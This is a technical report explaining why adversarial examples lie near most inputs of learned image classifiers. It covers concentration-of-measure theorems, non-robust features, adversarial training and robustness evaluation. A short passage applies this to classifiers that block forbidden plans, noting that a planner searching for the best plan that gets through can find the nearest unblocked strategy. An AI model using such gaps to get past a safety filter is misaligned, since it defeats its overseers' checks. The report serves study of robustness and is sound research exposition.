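# Why adversarial examples lie close to most inputs of learned classifiers, and whether the same holds for classifiers of plans and actions

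## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "permitted" or "forbidden" for a request. Engineers usually build one by collecting labelled examples and adjusting the internal numbers of a model, today most often a neural network, until its answers match the labels. Such a classifier can be right on nearly every ordinary input even though most of those inputs lie very close to one it gets wrong. In the best-known cases, a photograph looks the same to a viewer before and after the change, but the network labels the original correctly and the changed version as an ostrich.

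### Inputs, errors and distances

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. If each number is a coordinate, every possible image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space. Most of these possible images look like static. The classifier divides the space into one region per class, and the decision boundary is the surface where its output changes from one class to another.

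The error region is the set of inputs that the classifier labels incorrectly. An ordinary accuracy test estimates how often a new image falls in this region. It doesn't measure the distance from a typical image to the region, which is what matters here.

Researchers mostly use three distances. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every coordinate. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit on it lets every pixel change a little at once. Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of symbols differ, and suits strings of bits or words. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change that a test permits, measured in a stated distance. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of classifiers, set a budget for CIFAR-10 of either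 0.5 in L2 or 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets every value in the image change by up to eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. These limits came from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should survive any change within them. The distances don't model human perception, since shifting a whole picture by one pixel can be a big change in L2 that nobody would notice.

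### Discovery and first explanation

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest L2 change that would make a network give that label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. They found adversarial examples for every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. The altered images also fooled other networks surprisingly often, including some trained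 on different data. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, not because they are extremely non-linear, as early guesses had held. A linear function adds up weighted inputs, so in a high-dimensional space many tiny changes can add up to a large one. If this is right, finding an adversarial example should not require an elaborate search. It should be enough to compute the gradient of the network's loss (its training penalty for a wrong answer) with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel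 increases the loss, and then move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases it. This is the fast gradient sign method. With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, a change that would be large in a photograph but leaves black-and-white digits legible, it drove a simple linear classifier to 99.9% error and a deeper network to 89.4%. Such a crude step would rarely land in a tiny pocket, so the result supports the view that errors fill broad regions in certain directions, though it leaves open what else contributes to them.

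Both teams also tried adversarial training as a defense, which means attacking the network while it is learning and training it on the altered inputs with their correct labels. In the modern form, an inner loop searches for the change within the budget that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the network to lower the loss on the altered input. The inner loop is usually projected gradient descent, which takes several small gradient-sign steps and brings the total change back within the budget after each one. Goodfellow and colleagues used the one-step version, and their network's error rate under attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

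### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions of a successful attack in use. Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, h is the classifier's answer and c is the true label. The definitions differ in what they compare h(x′) with.

| Definition | The attack succeeds when | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | the classifier's answer changes |
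| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | the changed input gets a wrong answer |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | the answer differs from the original's true label |

The three definitions agree if the classifier was right about the original input and the change did not alter the true label. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers when only small changes are permitted, so Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice. The definitions can disagree when a permitted change can alter the true label. Suppose someone redraws a 3, stroke by stroke, into an 8, and the classifier changes its answer to "8". This is a successful attack under the first and third definitions, but not under the second, because the new answer is correct. A perfect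 classifier therefore has no adversarial examples under the second definition.

Changing a classifier's prediction can take many more changes to the input than making it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues calculated both numbers for rules that answer "yes" only when every bit on a list is 1. Suppose the true rule checks 6 bits and a learned rule checks those 6 plus 14 irrelevant ones. The learned rule is right on more than 98% of random bit strings, because both rules nearly always answer "no". An attacker must turn every 0 among the 20 bits into a 1 to change the learned rule's answer, which takes about 10 flips on average. Making the learned rule wrong takes only about 3 flips, because once the 6 relevant bits are all 1, the true answer is "yes" and the learned rule usually still answers "no". Counting changes of prediction therefore makes this classifier look about three times as robust as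 it is. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition for this reason, and "gets it wrong" has that meaning in the rest of this report.

### Robust accuracy

The usual summary figure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right under every change within the budget. It can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

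Nobody can try every change within a budget, and Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact figure is NP-hard (in effect, intractable at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore attack the classifier and count the inputs on which the attack fails. Some of these inputs may be safe, but the attack may have missed changes that would break others, so the count gives an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack can only lower it. The 17.9% error after adversarial training was measured with a single-step attack, so the true error may be higher. The standard test since 2020 has been AutoAttack, which *RobustBench* uses. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes how it combines four different attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Certificates give a lower bound.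 A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget alters the answer at a given input, but certificates often understate robustness by a wide margin.

The upper bound that an attack gives on robust accuracy can be very loose. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-examined a defence that had scored about 62% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The defence added random noise to its input and combined the outputs of several layers in an unusual way, so its gradients no longer pointed toward nearby errors. Using existing techniques, Zhang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws, attacked a copy of the model without the unusual combining step, and then fed the resulting images to the real model. Robust accuracy fell to 11%. An attack yields a valid upper bound only if someone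 checks that its outputs stayed within the limit on the size of the changes. A bug in the first version of their own evaluation had let the changes grow well past this limit, and they had to correct their results.

### The worst change and a random one

A linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images shows why errors can be so near and so hard to notice. It multiplies each of 3,072 inputs by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is plus or minus 1, and each input can change by at most 8/255, about 0.031.

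An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight and raises each input that has a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.031, so all 3,072 changes together reduce it by about 96.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so most of the effect cancels. The remaining effect has a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7. This set of changes and the previous one are equally large in L-infinity and in L2 and differ only in their pattern of signs, but their effects differ by a factor of √3,072, or about 55.

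Suppose a cat image scores 10. An attacker can bring it to the boundary by moving each input by 0.0033, which is less than one brightness step. A random change that moves each input by the same amount would reach the boundary only if it landed nearly six standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in 200 million tries. A tester who ran a million noisy copies of the image through this classifier would most likely find no failures.

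For other weights, the worst shift is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses this to write the adversarial training of a linear classifier as a single formula, with no inner search. The typical random shift is the budget times the L2 length of the weight vector. The ratio of the worst shift to the typical random shift reaches the square root of the dimension when all weights are equally large, and shrinks when a few weights dominate.

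Deep networks are not linear, but their decision boundaries are often flat enough near a given input for something similar to hold. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that when the boundary is flat or only slightly curved, noise in a random direction must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the classifier's answer, where d is the number of input dimensions. They also showed that when the search for an adversarial change is restricted to a random subset of directions with 1% of the dimensions, the change needed is only about ten times the unrestricted minimum.

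Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random changes on trained networks in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, and in a typical one a gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When these were up to twice the size of the successful attack, at least one caused an error on only 0.17% of the images. That share rose to 2.6% at five times the size and 41% at ten times. For a larger network on ImageNet, where inputs have 150,528 dimensions, the share at ten times the size was only 2.5%.

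Their theory predicts that random noise finds errors much less often than it did in their experiments. If a flat boundary lies at distance r from an image, and noise is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R in n dimensions, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most ½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10 and noise ten times the distance, that is about one in ten million per try, far too low to explain why 2,000 tries found errors for 41% of images. Either the real boundaries bend toward the image in places, or the gradient attack missed closer errors. Random testing therefore works somewhat better than the flat-boundary model implies when the noise is large, but it finds almost no errors at the noise sizes that matter to an attacker.

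Similarly, training on random noise fails because nearly all the noisy images are easy to classify. Goodfellow and colleagues added plus or minus ε at random to every pixel during training, and the network still misclassified 86.2% of the images altered by their attack, compared with 89.4% when trained without noise.

### Three separate questions

Asking whether a classifier is vulnerable can mean any of three questions, which can have different answers. One is whether an error lies near a typical input. This question is geometric, and some of the theory relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies near any set that is not very small.

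Another question is whether a search can find the error with little computation. The formal definitions require only that a bad x′ exists, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it might be computationally infeasible. For image networks it is usually easy, since one gradient calculation gives a good direction. Someone who cannot see inside the model has to work harder, using repeated queries or, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, attacks that carry over from a substitute model.

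The last question is whether anything is searching for these errors. Camera noise and bad weather do not follow the gradient, so a classifier can run for years and seldom encounter the errors that lie close to its inputs. An attacker makes these encounters more likely, as does any optimiser whose success depends on the classifier's answer.

A classifier that blocks forbidden plans may be right about almost every plan people would ordinarily propose and still fail when a planner searches for the best plan that gets through. This is because the search can settle on the nearest unblocked strategy, which is the plan most like a forbidden one among those that the definition of the forbidden class fails to cover. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is then a poor guide to how well the classifier will do on the plans it actually receives.

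## First account: in high dimensions most points lie near any error region

The geometric account of adversarial examples uses only one fact about a classifier, its error rate. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any given region, even a small one, whatever its shape. If that region is the set of inputs a classifier gets wrong, almost every input has an error close by. Better training could then help only by making errors extremely rare. The main results behind this account are theorems that hold for every possible classifier.

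### How fast a neighbourhood grows

If you colour the southern half of a globe of radius 1, and then every point within 0.1 of that half along the surface, the coloured share rises from 50% to about 55%. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image), the same step leaves less than one part in seven million uncoloured. This follows from a classical bound that *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies to classifiers. In n dimensions, the share of the sphere farther than ε from a given half is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

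The dimension matters because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, each typically has a size of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. So whichever direction is called north, nearly every point lies within a few hundredths of the equator, and a strip extending 0.1 north from the equator contains almost all of the northern half.

An error region could consist of thousands of scattered specks instead of a single hemisphere, and isoperimetric reasoning applies to both. The best-known isoperimetric result is that a ball has the smallest surface of all shapes with a given volume. A set with less surface also grows more slowly when one adds a thin layer around it, so the same reasoning can identify the slowest-growing set of each size. Paul Lévy showed that on a sphere this set is a round cap. Breaking the cap into pieces gives it more boundary, so it grows faster.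 If a narrow neighbourhood of a cap covers almost the whole sphere, a neighbourhood of the same width around any other set of that size covers at least as much.

The concentration function measures this growth in any space that has a distance and a probability distribution. Write μ(E) for the probability that a random point falls in the set E, and E_b for the set of all points within distance b of E. Then

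α(b) = 1 − inf { μ(E_b) : μ(E) ≥ ½ }.

α(b) is the largest share of the probability that can lie more than b away from a set holding at least half of it. Concentration of measure means that α(b) falls very quickly as b grows.

### The Gaussian case

The calculation is simplest when each coordinate of a point comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The slowest-growing sets are then half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. A point's distance to a half-space depends only on its coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, which follows the same bell curve regardless of the number of dimensions.

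A half-space with a probability of 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre. Half of all points lie on the same side of the centre as the half-space, so they are within 2.33 of it. Any other error region with a probability of 1% must also lie within 2.33 of at least half of all points. A typical point in 3,072 dimensions is √3,072, or about 55, from the centre, so 2.33 is about 4% of that distance. In three dimensions a typical point is about 1.7 from the centre, so a change of 2.33 would be larger than the point's whole distance from the centre.

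In general, if the standard deviation is σ and the error rate is μ, the median distance to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The table gives this bound for σ = 1.

| Error rate | Half of all points have an error within | 99% of all points have an error within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 |
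| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million only about doubles the distance to the nearest error. These limits don't depend on the dimension, while a typical point's distance from the centre grows with it.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of natural images, but noisy copies of a single image follow a Gaussian distribution if the noise does. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this to compare the bound with distances measured on real networks. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran a gradient attack from every copy, and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five of their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, this distance was close to the largest possible given the network's error rate on noisy copies. Adversarial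 training on CIFAR-10 increased the distance mainly by reducing that error rate.

The theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the clean image at their centre. In 3,072 dimensions, if the error region were everything more than about 57 standard deviations from the clean image, 1% of the noisy copies would fall in it, but the clean image would be far from all of it. But in the real networks that Ford and colleagues tested, the distance from a clean image to its nearest error was mostly close to what a flat boundary would give. In one case, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The copies were typically at a distance of about 31 from the original. A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

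### Two spheres

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tests the geometric account on data with a known distribution. It introduces a task, often called Adversarial Spheres in later work, in which a classifier must tell which of two spheres a point in 500 dimensions lies on. The spheres have the same centre, and their radii are 1 and 1.3. Checking whether the point's length is above or below 1.15 always gives the right answer.

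They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no errors. They then ran a gradient attack that rescaled each changed point to its original length, so the point stayed on its sphere and kept its true label. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors in the fully trained networks, although it could have missed some.

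Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error can't exceed roughly Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate on that sphere. The distance is again greatest when the errors form a cap. In 500 dimensions the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.21 for one in a million. They compared this limit with the distances measured for 60 trained networks, which covered every combination of three designs, five training set sizes and four random starting points. The measured distances were always close to the limit, both for a network with one hidden layer and for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. The comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because a million test points were too few to measure their error rates.

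The simplest of the three designs shows how a network can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. After rotating the input, it multiplies each of the 500 squared coordinates by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds 1. It makes no errors only if every weight lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it classified all 20 million test points correctly, but well over half of its weights were outside this range. On a random point, the effects of the weights that are too high and those that are too low nearly cancel. An attacker can push the total above 1 by taking a point on the inner sphere and shifting its length into the coordinates whose weights are too high.

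The same design reached a perfect solution, with no adversarial examples, when it trained on 50 million points instead of one million. High-dimensional geometry therefore doesn't force a classifier to make errors on this task, though it puts any errors that do exist close to most points. It remains to be explained why training so often leaves some errors.

### Any classifier that makes some errors

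Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument doesn't depend on spheres or bell curves. If a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within distance b of an error.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at least half of all inputs were farther than b from every error, and call these inputs safe. Because the safe set has probability at least one half, widening it by b leaves at most α(b) uncovered. The error region is larger than α(b), so it can't fit in the uncovered part, and some error must lie within b of a safe input. This contradicts the definition of safe. Widening the error region by a further distance b₂ extends the result from half of all inputs to all but a share α(b₂).

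If images are spread evenly over the unit cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1 equally likely, then α(b) is at most exp(−πb²), which falls to 1% at b = 1.21. Any classifier with an error rate slightly above 1% therefore has an error within 1.21 of more than half of all images, and within 2.42 of 99% of them. By comparison, two random images from this cube are typically √(3,072/6), or about 22.6, apart. An isoperimetric bound specific to the cube reduces the 1.21 to 0.93, so the general theorem is less precise here, though it applies to more distributions.

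According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, the theorem gives strong results for spheres, balls, cubes, Gaussian distributions, the possible orderings of a list, and strings of independent symbols. In all of them, the change needed to reach an error, relative to the size of the space, shrinks roughly as 1/√n. Even if the error rate falls as the dimension rises, this relative change still becomes negligible unless the error rate falls exponentially.

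### Classifiers that make no errors

These results all start from errors the classifier already makes. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020), in its review of earlier work, treats them as a separate family from bounds that hold even when the ordinary error rate is zero. Those bounds concern how a classifier divides up the space. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives the general principle that cutting a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable regions leaves most points close to a different region.

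Shafahi and colleagues proved a precise version for the unit cube. Let U be the peak density of a class, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1, and suppose the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class. For a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that some L2 change of at most ε takes it into another class, is at least

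1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

(The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

The proof uses the Gaussian result. Applying the bell curve's cumulative distribution to each coordinate of a Gaussian point gives an evenly distributed point in the cube. This map shrinks every distance by a factor of at least √(2π), about 2.5, so neighbourhoods in the cube grow at least 2.5 times as fast as in the Gaussian space. The part of the cube outside the class's region holds at least half of the volume, and its neighbourhood quickly grows to cover nearly all of the cube. The images outside that neighbourhood are safe, and multiplying their volume by U gives the largest share of the class that could be safe.

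With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is about 99.3%. A change of that size is small compared with the typical distance of 22.6 between random images. At ε = 0.5, the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10, the bound is still about 85%. But U = 1 is an extreme case, because a class with that peak density must be spread evenly over the entire cube, so all such classes would overlap completely. If ten separate classes each filled a tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10 and the bound for ε = 1 would be about 93%.

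The result depends heavily on U, which can be very large even when a class is only mildly restricted. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube that covers 93% of the range of every pixel, U is about 10⁹⁷ in 3,072 dimensions, and the bound gives no information until ε exceeds 8. The theorem can therefore be uninformative for a localized distribution, which has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension.

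The bound also depends on the choice of distance. Under L-infinity, it guarantees very little at the usual budget of 8/255. For example, one possible region is the half of the cube where a particular pixel is darker than mid-grey. Allowing every pixel to change by up to 8/255 extends this half to only about 53% of the cube, so no theorem that covers arbitrary regions of this size could guarantee much more.

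A perfect classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, so the theorem shows only that its classes are close together. The theorem applies equally to the labels a person would give every image in the cube. People see the same object in a photograph after a change of size 0.5, so photographs can't be spread out as evenly as in the examples with U = 1.

Shafahi and colleagues mention that letting the classifier answer "don't know" is another way to avoid the problem. It could then assign its ordinary classes to very small regions that are far apart. An attacker could still make it useless on many inputs by pushing them into the "don't know" region.

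### Errors of a chosen kind

An attacker may want a particular wrong answer, such as "permitted" for a forbidden request. In 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to these targeted errors and found that the extra distance is limited, even though the region for the chosen class may be a tiny part of the space.

Their argument widens the target region in two stages. The first stage widens it by about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), where V₀ is the volume of the smallest class region, which is enough to cover half of the cube. The second stage applies the earlier argument from there. The extra distance is about 0.86 for ten equal regions, about 1.5 for a thousand, and only about 2.1 for a region with one millionth of the cube's volume.

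This extra distance stays the same as the dimension rises, provided V₀ does. If an attacker may change each pixel by a fixed average amount, the total L2 distance available grows as √n, so the extra distance needed to choose which wrong answer the classifier gives shrinks toward zero as a share of that total. Their experiments with images between 64 and 400 pixels wide were consistent with this. Targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the absolute gap narrowed as resolution rose.

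The weak point is the assumption that V₀ doesn't shrink as dimensions are added. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues defend it by noting that m regions have an average volume of 1/m, but one region can still be far smaller than the rest. If the target's volume shrank exponentially with dimension, the extra distance would also grow as √n, so it would not disappear in relative terms. The theorem also counts any change to the chosen answer, but for the result to be an error in the strict sense, the classifier must already give that answer to some inputs of the original class.

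### What the theorems leave open

These theorems all assume that inputs are spread widely through the space, but photographs may occupy too small a part of it. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

Where the theorems apply, they prove that a nearby error exists but don't give a way to find it. Sampling at random around an input almost never finds one, for the same reason that random noise rarely fools a linear classifier. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) gives a search that succeeds in reasonable time when inputs are made of independent parts and distance is the number of parts changed.

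The algorithm goes through the input one part at a time. At each step it fills in the remaining parts at random, many times, to estimate the chance of ending in the error region. It changes the current part if doing so would multiply that chance by a large enough factor, or if keeping the existing value would reduce it too sharply. The number of changes is close to the smallest that the existence theorems guarantee, and the running time is polynomial in the number of parts and the inverse of the error rate. Etesami and colleagues extended the method to Gaussian inputs under L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. They did not claim that it rules out robust classifiers for images or speech.

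The search needs a way to check whether an input is an error, which means knowing the true label or at least being able to test it. It doesn't need access to the classifier's internal workings. It must also try inputs far from the original, even though the error it returns is close. Etesami and colleagues proved that a search can need exponentially many queries if it stays near the original or fixes all its queries in advance.

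The theorems also don't show which errors lie nearby. Two networks with the same error rate get the same guarantee, even if they err on completely different inputs. But Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool others too. Geometry alone doesn't explain this, because the nearest errors of two networks could lie in unrelated directions from the same image.

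## Second account: classifiers use real patterns that people ignore

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to the training data. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label. Networks learn these patterns because doing so improves their accuracy, and a small change to an image can replace the pattern of one class with that of another. Networks trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, which is the paper's explanation for why a change that fools one of them tends to fool the rest.

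On this view, a network that relies on patterns people ignore is working as trained. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor a cat's ears over an equally predictive texture that is too faint for people to see.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. They shift and scale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

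A feature is useful if it correlates with the label on ordinary data, which means that for some ρ > 0

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if some positive correlation remains after an attacker has made the most harmful permitted change to every input. In symbols, for some γ > 0,

E[ inf { y · f(x + δ) : δ ∈ Δ(x) } ] ≥ γ,

where Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes, for example all those with an L2 length of at most 0.5. A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the label on ordinary data, but its correlation falls below zero under attack.

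In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training gives weight to any useful feature, while adversarial training penalises reliance on features that the attacker can reverse.

The effect of an attack is easy to calculate for a linear feature, which is a weighted sum of the input values. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that its correlation under attack is

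E[y · f(x)] − ε‖a‖\*/‖a‖_Σ.

Here a is the list of weights, ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, and ‖a‖\* is the farthest a change of size 1 can move the sum. A feature is therefore fragile if it varies little from image to image compared with how far an attacker can move it. Goh split CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs into their main directions of variation and found that the finely detailed directions were less useful and less robust. No single direction stood out as both useful and non-robust, but adding up many weak ones produced a feature that was both.

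### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already studied this kind of combination in a toy model in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

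If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 features keeps the mean at 0.03 but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change every value by up to 2η, or 0.06, which is small compared with the natural spread of 1. Moving every weak feature by 0.06 toward the wrong class shifts their average from three standard deviations on the correct side of zero to three on the wrong side. The strong feature keeps its sign, because reversing it would take a change of more than 1.

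| Feature | Correlation with label | Correlation under attack | Accuracy alone | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |
| One weak feature | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of all weak features | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |

The most accurate classifier possible for this data weights every feature by the evidence it provides. It is right 99.95% of the time, but the attack cuts that to about 0.6%. The weak features together usually outweigh the strong one, so the classifier usually follows them when they disagree with the strong feature. Following the weak features is the best policy on ordinary data, but the attacker exploits it.

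Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier in this model with an ordinary error rate of μ has a robust accuracy of at most μp/(1 − p), which is 19μ here. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%.

The proof relies on the fact that a shift of 2η gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attacked input with label +1 and a correct strong feature therefore looks just like an ordinary input with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. Such ordinary inputs make up 5% of the data, and a classifier must get some of them right to be more than 95% accurate. Whenever it does, it misclassifies the attacked inputs that look the same, which are 19 times as common. Each percentage point of accuracy above 95% therefore reduces robust accuracy by at least 19 points. More training data wouldn't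 help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself.

Because of the same resemblance, the classifier's new answer may not be an error. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that this attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's own definition. Under the error-region definition, the answer is wrong only if the changed input still has its old label, and the toy distribution doesn't determine whether it does. Calling the answer wrong therefore requires a separate assumption that a change of 0.06 never alters the label.

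If we accept that rule, adversarial training works by discarding the weak features. A weak feature with weight w contributes ηw toward the right answer on average, and the attacker can subtract 2ηw, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a standard type of linear classifier. Adversarial training gave it 95% accuracy with or without an attack, whereas ordinary training gave it more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% under attack.

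They found similar behaviour in linear classifiers that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarially trained ones gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on a few strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training did.

The model predicts that robustness will lower accuracy, and Tsipras and colleagues measured such a drop in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had 92.20% accuracy. The table gives results for networks adversarially trained at three L-infinity budgets, each tested at its training budget.

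| Budget | Ordinary accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Adversarial training doesn't always lower ordinary accuracy. On MNIST, training with a small L2 budget slightly raised it, and helped more when there were few training images. Non-robust features can also cause errors on particular images even if they help on average. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to these features.

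The measured loss of accuracy may also be avoidable. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification, because images of different classes in the standard test sets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. This is compatible with the features account. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces one that is perfectly accurate and robust.

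### Training images without the fragile patterns

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether networks rely on fragile patterns in real photographs. Nobody has a list of these patterns to remove, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter, assuming that it relies mainly on robust features.

For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps so that the filter network's last internal layer responded to both images in much the same way. They gave the rebuilt image the first image's label. The features that the filter network uses therefore matched the label, while everything else came from an unrelated picture. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

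| Training of the tested network | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust filter | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the ordinary filter | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The new network became fairly robust although it never saw an attack during training. The control network gained no robustness, so rebuilding images can't explain the improvement. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps lowered robust accuracy by no more than two points. Networks with a different design from the filter's gave the same results, which counts against the idea that the rebuilt images merely encoded the filter's weights.

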